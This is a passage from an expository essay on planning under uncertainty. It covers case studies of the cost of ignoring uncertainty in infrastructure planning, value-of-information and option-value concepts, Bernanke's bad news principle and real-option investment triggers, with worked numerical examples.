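Other recent studies report losses larger than the cost of the best plan. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) considers how to protect hospitals and nursing homes in Texas from tropical cyclone floods. The planner first decides how high to build the flood defences at each site, within a fixed budget. If a flood then rises above a site's defences, the site must close and send its patients elsewhere. The data cover 3,752 facilities, 122 of them exposed to flooding.

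The naive planner replaces the range of possible floods at each site with its average depth. For example, if a nursing home has a one-in-ten chance of a five-foot flood and otherwise stays dry, its average flood depth is six inches. A wall built for six inches of water will not keep the home open in a five-foot flood, which is the only flood that could happen there.

The VSS was $210 million with a budget of $50 million, $564 million with $300 million and $755 million with $600 million. The study's percentages imply that the plan based on average flood depths left expected losses of about $766 million at all three budgets. Evidently, $50 million or less bought all the protection that the averages called for, so the plan did not use the rest. Planning for the full range of floods reduced expected losses to $556 million, $202 million and $10 million, respectively.

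Not all of this is net gain, because the losses leave out the cost of the walls. Raising the budget from $300 million to $600 million, for example, reduced expected losses by only $192 million. The VSS grew with the budget partly because only one of the planners was spending the money. The figure for the smallest budget is the most convincing, because the better plan saved $210 million and could have spent at most $50 million more than the other plan.

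*Optimal power expansion planning under uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest figures. It models investment in power stations in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe from 2025 to 2050, with demand and the river flow that drives hydroelectric dams varying from year to year. It compares a plan that adjusts investment as the years pass with one that is drawn up for expected conditions and kept for the whole period. In Ethiopia, the adjustable plan has an expected cost of $15.7 billion and the fixed one $377.9 billion. In Zimbabwe, the figures are $9.8 billion and $90.1 billion.

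Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed cost of power cuts. Under the fixed plan, Ethiopia spends about $3.7 billion less on building and running power stations, but 78 terawatt-hours of demand go unmet, roughly as much electricity as the country would generate in all of 2050. Abate and colleagues warn that the result is not a forecast of what a country would gain by adopting their method. With other plausible values for a unit of lost electricity, the avoided shortages in Ethiopia are worth from $179 billion to $728 billion.

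The ranking of the two plans is much less sensitive to this assumption. Based on the published totals, shortages would have to cost about a hundredth of what was assumed for the fixed plan to do as well as the adjustable one in either country. So the adjustable plan is clearly better, but the $362 billion figure is a poor guide to how much better.

This comparison also mixes two mistakes, because the naive planner uses averages and never revises the schedule, even after years of power cuts. The British planner was allowed to respond in 2020, which kept most of the losses down. An Ethiopian planner who started from the same averages but ordered more power stations when the power cuts began would do much better than $377.9 billion, although a hydroelectric dam in the model takes five years to build.

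### Which single figure?

The British results depended on which scenario the planner believed in, and this dependence is starker in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (Dong, Talkington and Xie, 2026). The study uses a simplified grid for the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States, with seven large proposed data centres. The planner must strengthen the lines before knowing which projects will go ahead. The study covers 397 combinations of probabilities for the seven projects.

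A planner who used each project's probability of going ahead had an average cost of $31.1 million a year, including the cost of unmet demand. A planner who assumed that every project would go ahead built too much and paid $43.6 million. Planners who screened out the less likely projects and treated the rest as certain paid $72.7 million with a cut-off at 30 percent and $499 million with a cut-off at 80 percent.

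In one of the cases, screening out unlikely projects risks a large power shortfall. Five of the projects each have an 80 percent chance of going ahead, and two each have a 10 percent chance. A planner who leaves out the two unlikely projects spends $3.3 million a year on the lines, but there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the two will go ahead. If the five likely projects and a particular one of the unlikely ones are all built, the grid falls short by about 121,000 megawatt-hours a year, valued in the study at $1.2 billion. Planning with the probabilities reduces this shortfall to about 5,600 megawatt-hours for an extra $15 million a year in investment.

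Assuming that everything will be built also ignores uncertainty, but erring in this direction costs less. As the assumed cost of unmet demand rises, the plan that uses the probabilities becomes more like the plan that assumes the worst, so planning for the worst loses less. The same rise makes it more expensive to plan around a single optimistic figure.

The table compares the studies. The extra cost is the amount by which the naive plan's expected cost exceeds that of the best plan.

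| Study | Single figure used | Best plan's expected cost | Extra cost | What the naive planner can change later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Weijde and Hobbs | One of six scenarios | £123.6 billion | £4 million to £487 million | Which lines to add in 2020 |
| Dong and colleagues | All projects go ahead | $31.1 million a year | $12.4 million a year | How to run the grid |
| Dong and colleagues | Only projects with a chance of at least 80 percent go ahead | $31.1 million a year | $468 million a year | How to run the grid |
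| Toplu-Tutay and colleagues, $50 million budget | Average flood depth | $556 million | $210 million | Where to send patients |
| Abate and colleagues, Ethiopia | Expected demand and river flow | $15.7 billion | $362 billion | No investment decisions |

In all the cases with large losses, falling short is far worse than having too much, the single figure leaves no margin, and the planner cannot fix the mistake in time. The same features explain why the traveller's 100 minutes led to such a large loss. Losses were small when the options were close substitutes, when the planner could add what was missing later, or when the single figure happened to leave a margin.

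These studies probably overstate what a typical planner loses, for two reasons. Each proposes or demonstrates a method for planning under uncertainty, and researchers are likely to try such methods on problems where uncertainty matters. More importantly, few engineers build for the bare average. Water planners traditionally add a safety factor to whatever they build, and a crude margin like this can capture most of the benefit. If the traveller added only 20 minutes to the 100, half the ideal margin, the average cost would fall to about 180 minutes, a reduction equal to four-fifths of the possible saving. It would be fairer to compare a full analysis with an average plus a sensible margin, and that gap is probably much smaller.

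### Where do the probabilities come from?

To calculate an EVIU, the analyst needs the probabilities that the naive planner left out. If those probabilities are wrong, the plan that appears best may not be, and the calculated loss may not be real.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of wrong probabilities by making plans with one set of probabilities and evaluating them with another, in more than 157,000 pairings. Wrong probabilities raised the probabilistic plan's average cost from $31.1 million to $37.2 million a year. This was still less than the $43.6 million for assuming that every project would go ahead, and the probabilistic plan was cheaper in 82 percent of the pairings. It stayed cheaper on average even when the probability for at least one project was wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

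The test is easier than reality because it treats the projects as independent, whereas a slump in demand for computing could stop most of them at once. It also pairs the sets of probabilities evenly, so the planner is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, whereas a planner who believed every developer's promises would always err towards optimism.

*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing the uncertainty about a probability often has no value for the decision. In the dam example, suppose the town's experts disagree, and the chance of a dry climate is equally likely to be 10 percent or 40 percent. The average is still 25 percent, so the expected costs are still $95 million for the small dam and $100 million for the large one. The disagreement would matter only if the town could find out who was right before making its last choice.

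### The option that nobody listed

A more serious objection is that an EVIU compares only the options on the list. Suppose the town could also build the small dam on stronger foundations for $75 million and raise it later for another $45 million if the climate turns dry. The costs in millions of dollars are now as follows.

| Dam | Wet climate (75%) | Dry climate (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
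| Small | 70 | 170 | 95 |
| Large | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small, can be raised | 75 | 120 | 86.25 |

The dam that can be raised is the best choice by $8.75 million, so ignoring uncertainty now costs money. The earlier figure of zero was correct for the two original dams, but it didn't show that a better option was missing.

Planners who use single-figure analysis are especially likely to overlook flexible designs. If the town knew the climate would stay wet, it would build the small dam and save $5 million on foundations. If it knew the climate would turn dry, it would build the large dam and avoid the expense of raising a smaller one later. The flexible dam is second best in both cases. The same is true of any design that costs extra only because it can be changed later, since someone who knew the future would never pay for that ability. Running the analysis again for other scenarios doesn't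 help, because each run assumes that the future is known.

In the British study, the best plan overall was to lay the two offshore cables and leave the existing lines alone, though this was not the best plan for any of the six scenarios. A planner who worked out the ideal upgrades for each scenario and picked the ones that appeared most often would probably have chosen one cable and the upgrade to the existing lines. That would have cost only £7 million more, but the difference may not always be so small.

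Engineers who work on flexible design reply that they decide which options go on the list. They look for the uncertain quantities that would change the preferred size or type, identify what would make it possible to change the design later, estimate what that would cost, and add the resulting option to the list before doing any calculations. This may mean stronger foundations for a dam or early planning work for a power line. According to van der Weijde and Hobbs, California's grid operator decided to pay for planning and design studies for lines to several possible wind, solar and geothermal areas, so that it could build quickly once it became clear where the power stations would go.

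Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, took this approach to a proposed dam near Mombasa, in Kenya. Climate models consistently project a warmer climate there but differ on whether it will be wetter or drier. An earlier World Bank study had proposed two sizes of reservoir, 80 or 120 million cubic metres. The researchers added a third option, a smaller dam that engineers could later raise to the larger capacity. For each possible change in rainfall, from a 30 percent fall to a 30 percent rise, they calculated how observing it would alter the forecast for the following decades, so that the plan could depend on the climate observed so far.

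In the main scenario, the flexible dam was the best first choice in 90 percent of 1,000 simulated future climates, and in about 90 percent of those cases nobody needed to raise it. The small dam cost less than the large one in about 70 percent of the simulations, but caused severe and expensive shortages in the rest. The flexible dam did about as well as the small one in those 70 percent and avoided much of the damage in the others.

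The large dam was better where the first years were already hot and dry enough, because building the small dam and then raising it costs more than building the large one at the start. The result also depended on the discount rate and the level of demand. The flexible dam usually stays at its original height, so most of the people who pay for its stronger design will never benefit from it, which may make the design hard to defend in a budget meeting.

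Flexible design answers the objection only to the extent that designers think of the right options, and no formula will suggest an option such as stronger foundations. But a planner can calculate the most that an unlisted design could save by comparing the chosen option with the best possible design for each future, as if that future were known. In the invented example, the small dam is the best possible design if the climate stays wet, but costs $70 million more than the best design if it turns dry, which is $17.5 million too much on average. No flexible design could save more than that average, because none can do better in a known future than the design made for it. If the possible saving is small, the planner can stop looking for other designs.

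### A cheap test

Calculating the EVIU in full requires the same probabilistic analysis whose value it is meant to measure, so the result comes too late to help a planner decide whether to do that analysis. Before starting, the planner needs a rough idea of whether the EVIU is likely to be close to zero.

The simplest way is to vary the main inputs over plausible ranges and see whether the preferred option changes. Van der Weijde and Hobbs point out that if the same first step is best in every scenario, it is also best when the planner considers all the scenarios together, whatever their probabilities, because no option can do better on average than one that is never beaten in any scenario. The planner can then ignore the uncertainty at no cost, as long as the scenarios cover what could happen. This also rules out any flexible design, since the ceiling described above is zero.

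If the preferred option changes in some cases, the planner should note how far the original choice falls behind the new favourite in each case, and roughly how likely that case is. Much more work is justified if even one plausible case has a very large loss, but not if the preferred option changes often with little loss each time, as in the choice among the Scottish lines.

As with the Swiss nuclear waste sites, the effect on the decision matters, not the size of the change in the estimate. Straub and colleagues report that decision-based sensitivity measures have long existed but have received little attention in engineering and environmental practice.

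The analysis should also vary inputs together, because changing one at a time can hide a sudden, large loss. A traveller who leaves 120 minutes ahead will catch the plane if the drive takes 75 minutes, or if the airline wants passengers at the gate 40 minutes before departure, but will miss it if both happen.

Applying the test to the original airport problem takes a minute. The drive takes less than about 43 minutes one time in ten and more than about 84 minutes one time in ten. With a 43-minute drive, a traveller who left 100 minutes ahead has wasted 17 minutes. With an 84-minute drive, the same traveller misses the plane and loses about 400 minutes, which leaving 24 minutes earlier would have prevented. These two cases are enough to show that the traveller should leave earlier, but not exactly how much earlier.

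## What is it worth to learn something before committing?

The airport traveller could check the traffic before deciding when to leave. A town choosing a dam could pay for a rainfall study, or put off the decision and watch the climate for a few years. *Value-of-information* analysis estimates how much such knowledge is worth to the person deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the method in the early 1960s, and Ronald Howard generalized it in 1966.

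Suppose a landowner must decide today whether to develop a site. Development earns $5 million in the first year. After that it either earns another $30 million or loses $20 million, with equal probability. The average total is $10 million, and leaving the land alone earns nothing, so the landowner should develop.

Decision analysts often imagine a clairvoyant, who in Chávez and Shachter's description can answer any unambiguous question of fact but cannot advise on what to do. If the clairvoyant foresees the gain, the landowner develops and makes $35 million. If the clairvoyant foresees the loss, the landowner leaves the site alone and avoids losing $15 million overall. The average result is $17.5 million, which is $7.5 million better than developing blindly. This difference is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), and it is the most the landowner should pay for any information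 about the site. With the same symbols as before,

$$\text{EVPI}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_d u(d,x)\big]-\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[u(d,x)].$$

Real surveys and forecasts are imperfect. Someone who receives a report $y$ can pick the best option for that report, but still has to average over whatever remains unknown. The value of the report is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[u(d,x)\mid y]\big]-\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[u(d,x)].$$

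A free report is worth at least zero, because the chooser can ignore it, and at most as much as perfect information. It is worth nothing if the same option is best after every possible report, as in the party example, because that option's average over all the possible reports equals the average it had at the start.

Suppose the landowner can get a forecast that is right with probability $r$, whichever outcome is coming. After a forecast of a loss, developing is worth $35(1-r)-15r=35-50r$ million dollars on average. This is positive if $r$ is below 0.7, so a forecast that is right 65 percent of the time is better than a guess but has no value, because the landowner would still develop after a forecast of a loss. A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 2.5 million dollars, and one that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 5 million dollars.

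Two forecasts can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Say two independent forecasters are each right 65 percent of the time. If both predict a loss, the chance of a loss is about 78 percent, which is enough to stop the landowner from developing. Hearing both is worth about $1 million, but an analyst who valued each forecast separately would have bought neither.

### Learning by waiting

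Now suppose the landowner can also wait a year, by which time it will be clear whether the later payoff is a gain or a loss. Waiting gives up the first year's $5 million. A landowner who waited but learned nothing would develop next year and make $5 million on average. One who learns the payoff will develop only if it is a gain, and so has an even chance of making $30 million, or $15 million on average. Developing now makes $10 million on average, so waiting is $5 million better.

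The table compares this with two narrower spreads that have the same average. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Later payoff | Develop now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | EVPI if one must decide now | EVPI if one may wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 or −20 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| +20 or −10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| +15 or −5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

A landowner who ignores uncertainty compares 10 with 5 and develops at once in all three cases. This is a mistake in the first case, where the EVIU is $5 million. Ignoring uncertainty costs nothing in the other two, because developing is as good as waiting in the second and better in the third.

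In the third case, even the clairvoyant's answer is worth nothing. The worst outcome of developing now is a $5 million loss that cancels the first year's earnings, so no answer would give the landowner a reason not to go ahead.

In the first case, perfect information at the outset is worth $7.5 million to a landowner who must decide today but only $2.5 million to one who may wait. The landowner who may wait will find out anyway, so knowing early adds only the first year's $5 million, and only in the half of cases where development is a good idea. A planner who has already kept a choice open should therefore pay less for early forecasts.

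### Two option values

Economists have two measures of what the chance to wait is worth. The first comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, argued in 1974 that cost–benefit analysis undervalues an untouched valley or forest when it leaves out what people could learn before destroying it. This extra value became known as *quasi-option value*, and Michael Hanemann developed the idea further in 1989. The second measure comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, which treats the right to build a factory like a financial option.

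For a while it was unclear whether the two option concepts were the same. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher argued in 2000 that they were, Mensink and Requate found a faulty inequality in his proof in 2005, and Fisher then conceded the point.

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains how quasi-option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. For the landowner with the widest spread, it is the $15 million from waiting and learning minus the $5 million from waiting without learning, or $10 million. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the most the landowner can get when waiting is possible minus the most the landowner can get when the choice is now or never. That is $15 million minus $10 million, or $5 million. The two measures differ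 here by the $5 million of first-year earnings that the landowner gives up by waiting.

Traeger's general formula needs one more quantity, the *simple option value*, which is what the chance to go ahead later would be worth if one learned nothing in the meantime. For the landowner this is $5 million. Write QOV for the quasi-option value, SOV for the simple option value, DPOV for Dixit and Pindyck's value, and NPV for the net present value of going ahead now instead of never. If waiting and learning is worth $W$ and going ahead now is worth $C$, then

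$$\text{DPOV}=\text{QOV}+\text{SOV}-\max(\text{NPV},0)-\min(W-C,0).$$

With the widest spread, the formula gives $10+5-10-0=5$, as it should. With the narrowest, the quasi-option value is 2.5, and the formula gives $2.5+5-10+2.5=0$. The last term keeps the result from going negative, since an option to wait can't be worth less than zero when nobody has to use it.

By this formula, a landowner should wait if the quasi-option value plus the simple option value exceeds the net present value (NPV). It is a mistake to compare the quasi-option value alone with the NPV. With the widest spread, the quasi-option value and the NPV are both $10 million, which suggests a tie, but waiting is $5 million better. Dixit and Pindyck's value is easier to use, because the landowner should wait whenever it is positive and otherwise follow the ordinary NPV rule.

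Quasi-option value is the value of flexibility, $w$, in the earlier condition for when the choice changes. In Pindyck's widget factory example, it is $113, the gain from being able to respond to the price. Dixit and Pindyck's value is $86, the amount by which waiting is worth more than building now. The 2015 paper doubles every price and cost in the example and gets $227 and $173, respectively.

The names are easy to mix up. The OECD chapter describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delay, but its final formula is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, developing now or preserving forever. For the landowner this gives $5 million, which is Dixit and Pindyck's figure.

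Either measure can be the larger. According to the 2015 paper, Hanemann was wrong to say that quasi-option value could never be less than what amounts to Dixit and Pindyck's value. Suppose the landowner's first year of development would lose $8 million instead of earning $5 million. Developing now is then worth −$3 million, but waiting is still worth $5 million without learning and $15 million with it. Quasi-option value is still $10 million, but Dixit and Pindyck's value is now $15 million. Yet a landowner who used averages would compare −$3 million with $5 million and wait anyway, so ignoring uncertainty would cost nothing.

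The 2015 paper concludes that quasi-option value has limited use in applied work. Traeger agrees that Dixit and Pindyck's value gives the simpler decision rule, but prefers quasi-option value for explaining a decision because it separates the gain from learning from the cost of delay. One needs that separation to see when uncertainty matters.

### Only the bad news counts

Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, used similar reasoning to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that he published in 1983, reduces the decision to a comparison. Invest now only if

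$$\text{cost of delay}\;>\;\text{chance of regret}\times\text{average size of the regret},$$

where regret means learning next period that one should not have invested. For the landowner, delay costs $5 million. With the widest spread, the right-hand side is half of $20 million, so it is better to wait. With the narrowest it is half of $5 million, so it is better to develop. At +20 or −10 the two sides are equal.

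The size of the possible gain does not affect the advantage of waiting. If the good outcome were worth $300 million instead of $30 million, developing now would be worth $145 million and waiting $150 million, still a difference of $5 million. A project that later earns $6 million or loses $5 million is worth only $5.5 million if started now, but the landowner should start it at once because waiting is worth $3 million. Bernanke concluded that net present value is an unreliable guide to irreversible investments unless it is negative or there is no chance to wait.

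This is known as the *bad news principle*. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that an investor collects the profits that follow good news whether they invest now or wait for the news, so the two plans differ only in what happens before it arrives. Maoz also concludes that a regulation that cuts profits only above the level at which a firm enters makes a project less valuable but need not change that entry level.

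The principle is about when to commit. The good outcome still matters for other decisions, such as how much to pay for the land. The principle also assumes the probabilities are fixed. If good news becomes more likely, bad news becomes less likely, and the case for waiting weakens.

Bernanke's larger example is an economy that imports energy when exporters unexpectedly form a cartel. Firms can build energy-saving equipment, which is better if the cartel lasts, or energy-using equipment, which is better if it collapses. Either may look more profitable than holding cash, but firms may build neither until they know how long the cartel will last. This waiting can cause a slump even if average returns haven't changed and firms aren't risk-averse. The slump ends when the uncertainty is resolved, and uncertainty that nobody expects to be resolved soon doesn't cause one.

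### When beliefs are likely to change

The landowner may learn everything or nothing, but more often news will shift the chances without settling the matter. Jones and Ostroy show that the more someone's beliefs are likely to vary before the last choice, the stronger the case for a flexible position.

A version of Chávez and Shachter's party example illustrates this. If the chance of sun is 60 percent, a party in the garden is worth $60 on average. Suppose a forecast will change that chance to 90 percent or 30 percent, with equal probability. A host who has committed to the garden expects $90 or $30, which still averages $60. A host who can choose after the forecast takes the garden if the chance of sun is 90 percent and the house, worth $47, if it is 30 percent. This raises the average to $68.50. A perfect forecast would raise it to $80.

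This argument holds only if the forecast leaves the average chance of sun unchanged and the host receives the same forecast whatever they chose first. Sometimes only people who commit get to learn, which can reverse the conclusion. The argument also requires that one of the two options leave no later choice. If both are partly flexible, better information can favour the one with fewer choices.

Suppose another host can choose between the garden, the house and the porch. With a 60 percent chance of sun and no forecast, the porch is the best of the three at $62, so having it available is worth $2. With either forecast, the host will choose the garden or the house, so the porch adds nothing. A compromise like the porch is therefore worth paying $1 for if people have to act without knowing the weather, but not if they expect a good forecast.

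The condition about averages is easy to break by accident. To find out which choice holds up best as beliefs change, Chávez and Shachter also treat every probability of sun from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The porch then falls short of the best choice by about $7 on average and the garden by about $12, so the porch looks more flexible. But their host started out 80 percent sure of sun, and spreading the chances evenly lowers the average to 50 percent. At 50 percent the porch is the best choice even if the host will learn nothing more, so much of its apparent flexibility comes from the lower average probability of sun.

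### Paying to change one's mind

Changing a decision usually costs something. Chávez and Shachter show that when decision makers have to pay for both the information and the switch, a flexible option may be worse than a firm commitment, even for those who would always act on the information.

In the original party example, with a 70 percent chance of sun, changing the plan was worthwhile because moving the tables cost only $5. If moving them costs more than $8.30, the porch is no longer the better first choice.

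If moving the tables cost $10, the host would stay on the porch after a forecast of sun but still go indoors after a forecast of rain. The forecast would change what the host does about a third of the time, but this plan is worth $69.20, slightly less than the $70 from committing to the garden outright.

Better information justifies a higher switching cost. If the forecast were always right, the porch would remain the best first choice until moving the tables cost more than about $23, because the host would leave the porch only for rain, when moving helps most.

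### What early commitment costs in practice

Few estimates of quasi-option value exist for real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it. However, this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. An earlier study by Albers and colleagues had a similar result.

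Surveys can give much larger figures. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people in Iowa about paying to clean up a local lake. They estimated that the compensation people would need to decide now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75 percent of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. But the sample was small and the choice was hypothetical.

Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, calculated how much a household with two financial goals loses by committing early. One goal is to pay a child's college bill, which is due in 18 years and has a median of $124,000. The other is to cover an emergency, such as a lost job, that costs about $30,000 and could come at any time, but takes five years on average. The household must pay for the emergency if it has the money. A flexible household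 can decide whether to pay for college when the bill comes, while a committed one has promised to pay if it can, as with a prepaid tuition contract. The household tries to maximise a weighted average of its chances of meeting the two goals.

If a household gives college at least as much weight as the emergency, it loses nothing by committing its money to college. Paying the bill achieves that goal for certain, while keeping the money could at most secure a goal that matters no more. The households in the study therefore put only 10 percent of the weight on college and 90 percent on the emergency. If the emergency is still to come, such a household should pay for college only if this lowers its chance of meeting the emergency by no more than about 11 percentage points.

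Suppose the bill is $124,000 and the household has $130,000. Paying would leave $6,000, and a formula in the paper implies that even if the household could borrow without limit to invest, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of turning that into $30,000 in time, so it should refuse to pay. With $100,000 it could not have paid anyway, and with $160,000 it could pay and still cover the emergency. The loss from committing is therefore largest at intermediate levels of wealth.

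Even there, the loss is small in the study's main case. The commitment matters only if the emergency has not yet happened when the college bill arrives, and the chance of that after 18 years is less than 3 percent. A bound in the paper implies that committing at the start lowers the household's weighted chance of success by at most about 2.2 percentage points. The bound is much higher, about 27 points, for a household whose emergency arrives at a rate of 6 percent a year.

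The commitment can affect what the household does much more than it affects the value at the start. One month before the college deadline, a household that started with about $36,000 and has not yet had its emergency is expected to hold about 30 percentage points more of its wealth in risky assets if it can still refuse the bill. But few households reach that point without an emergency, so the difference in behaviour has little effect on the value at the start. The calculation leaves out whatever the household gets in return for committing. In the main case, a tuition contract whose locked-in price raised the weighted chance of success by 2.2 points would make up for the lost flexibility at any level of wealth.

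## How large a margin should one demand before giving up the option to wait?

The landowner knew the news would arrive in a year, but a firm that owns an oil field or an empty plot often has no such date. It can invest now or in twenty years, and the value of the finished project keeps changing in the meantime, so the firm needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Under the ordinary NPV rule, it would invest as soon as the project was worth more than it cost. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, observes that finance students are often troubled by spending $500 million on a factory worth $500.001 million, though they can seldom explain why. They are right to be troubled, because a firm that waits can avoid building a factory whose value is about to fall.

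Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out in 1986 how far a project's value should exceed its cost before a firm commits. In their model, the project costs a fixed amount $K$ no matter when the firm invests, the firm can never recover the money, and the right to invest never expires. The finished project would be worth $V$ today. This value follows a random walk in percentage terms, so a 10 percent rise is as likely when $V$ is $50 million as when it is $500 million, and past changes don't help predict future ones. The volatility $\sigma$ is roughly the standard deviation of the percentage change over a year. The interest rate is $r$. The payout rate $\delta$ is the finished project's yearly income as a share of its value. The firm goes without this income while it waits.

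Suppose the firm decides to invest when the project's value first reaches some trigger $P$, which is above today's $V$. The right to invest is then worth

$$(P-K)\left(\frac{V}{P}\right)^{b}.$$

The first part is the profit at the moment of investing. The second is what a dollar received at that moment is worth today, allowing both for the delay and for the chance that the moment never comes. The exponent is

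$$b=\frac12-\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

A risk-neutral investor expects $V$ to grow at $r-\delta$ a year, since growth and payout together must match the interest rate $r$. On average, $V^b$ grows faster, partly because it is a convex function of $V$ and so gains from volatility. Its average growth rate is $(r-\delta)b+\tfrac12\sigma^2b(b-1)$, and the formula for $b$ gives the positive power at which this rate equals $r$. Something that grows at the interest rate on average is worth the same today whether one collects it now or later. So $V^b$ today must equal $P^b$ times today's value of a dollar received when $V$ reaches the trigger $P$, which makes that dollar worth $(V/P)^b$.

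To find the best trigger, consider raising $P$ by 1 percent. The profit rises by about $P/(P-K)$ percent, while today's value of each dollar of profit falls by about $b$ percent. It pays to keep raising the trigger until the two are equal, which happens at

$$V^{*}=\frac{b}{b-1}\,K.$$

The firm should therefore demand a margin of $K/(b-1)$. Higher volatility lowers $b$ and raises the margin. A higher payout raises $b$ and lowers the margin, because waiting costs more. If the project pays out nothing, $b$ is 1 and the firm should never invest, because it gives up nothing by waiting.

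Without volatility, the best trigger falls to $K$ as long as the payout rate is at least the interest rate, so a firm that ignores volatility follows the NPV rule. If the payout rate is lower, the project's average value grows over time, and even a firm that ignores volatility would wait until $V$ reached $rK/\delta$.

### Why the exact trigger matters little

Sick's conference address *Will Real Options Ever Get the Respect They Deserve?* uses an example with a cost of $100, volatility of 30 percent, and interest and payout rates of 3 percent each. The exponent is then 1.457 and the best trigger is about $319, so the firm should wait until the project is worth more than three times its cost. The table shows the results of various triggers if the project is worth $100 today, so that investing immediately would just break even.

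| Trigger | Profit on investing | Chance of ever investing | Value today of $1 received then | Value of the plan today | Share of the best plan's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (invest now) | $0 | 100% | $1.00 | $0 | 0% |
| $120 | $20 | 83% | $0.77 | $15.3 | 38% |
| $150 | $50 | 67% | $0.55 | $27.7 | 69% |
| $200 | $100 | 50% | $0.36 | $36.4 | 90% |
| $250 | $150 | 40% | $0.26 | $39.5 | 98% |
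| $319 | $219 | 31% | $0.18 | $40.4 | 100% |
| $400 | $300 | 25% | $0.13 | $39.8 | 99% |
| $600 | $500 | 17% | $0.07 | $36.7 | 91% |

With a higher trigger, a firm makes a larger profit when it invests, but it is less likely to invest and waits longer if it does. A firm that waits for $319 has less than a one-in-three chance of ever investing, and if it does, the average wait is about 26 years. Near the best trigger, the gain in profit and the loss from delay almost cancel, so any trigger from $250 to $400 secures at least 98 percent of the best plan's value.

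Sick explains this with the *smooth pasting* condition from option theory. On a graph against $V$, the curve for the value of the right to invest meets the line for the profit from investing at once, $V-K$, at the best trigger, and the two have the same slope there. A firm therefore loses almost nothing by investing when $V$ is slightly below or slightly above the trigger.

The curve falls much faster below the best trigger than above it. A trigger $119 too low costs about as much as one $281 too high. McDonald also found that waiting too long is usually better than investing too soon, and that the NPV rule gives the worst trigger of all.

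The NPV rule does so badly here because it tells a firm to invest as soon as the project's value reaches its cost. If the project starts out worth less than it costs, and the firm checks its value constantly, the firm will invest when the profit is exactly zero. It will therefore never profit from the right to invest in such projects. If the project is already worth twice its cost when the firm finds it, investing at once makes $100 from a right worth $111, or 90 percent of the best possible value. At $V=150$ the firm would secure 69 percent, and at $V=300$ it would give up only about 25 cents out of $200.

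As in the earlier choices between two options, ignoring volatility costs the most when the options seem tied, which here is at break-even. When the project's value is well above its cost, that value would have to fall a long way before the firm regretted investing.

### Misjudging volatility and ignoring it

A firm rarely knows the volatility exactly. Suppose it is really 30 percent, but Sick's firm believes it is 20 percent. The formula then gives a trigger of about $222 instead of $319, but the firm still gets 94 percent of the best plan's value. If it believes the volatility is 40 percent, it waits for $444 and gets 97 percent. Even if it believes the volatility is only 10 percent, it chooses a trigger of $150 and gets 69 percent. It gets nothing only if it assumes there is no volatility and invests at $100.

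A poor estimate of volatility is often good enough, but ignoring it can be disastrous if the project is near break-even. The first allowance for volatility adds the most value. Raising the trigger from $100 to $150 adds $27.7 to the value of the plan, and raising it further to $319 adds only $12.7 more.

The payout rate is just as hard to estimate and matters as much. Doubling it from 3 to 6 percent lowers the best trigger from $319 to $200. A firm that mistook one rate for the other would get 90 percent of the best value if it used the lower trigger, and 86 percent if it used the higher one.

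This tolerance applies to the timing of the investment but not to the price of the right to invest, which depends heavily on volatility. With the project at break-even, the right is worth about $15 at 10 percent volatility, $29 at 20 percent, $40 at 30 percent and $50 at 40 percent. A firm that believed volatility was 10 percent when it was actually 30 percent would sell a $40 right for $20. If it instead kept the right and used its mistaken trigger of $150, its plan would still be worth nearly $28. An oil company bidding for drilling rights therefore needs a better estimate of volatility than one deciding when to drill on land it already holds.

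The tolerance for error is also smaller when the right to wait is worth less. A trigger 20 percent too high costs about 1 percent of the right's value in Sick's example, but about 7 percent if the true volatility is 10 percent. McDonald proves that, in general, the right's value becomes less sensitive to the choice of trigger as the right becomes more valuable. He calculated which triggers secure at least 90 percent of the best value when the interest rate is 8 percent, volatility is 30 percent and the project's income is not expected to grow. If investors require a return of 5 percent on the project, the best trigger is 2.96 times the cost, and any trigger from 1.91 to 5.52 times the cost meets that standard. If they require 20 percent, waiting means giving up much more income, so the best trigger is only 1.32 times the cost and the acceptable range shrinks to between 1.19 and 1.53.

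### Hurdle rates and other rules of thumb

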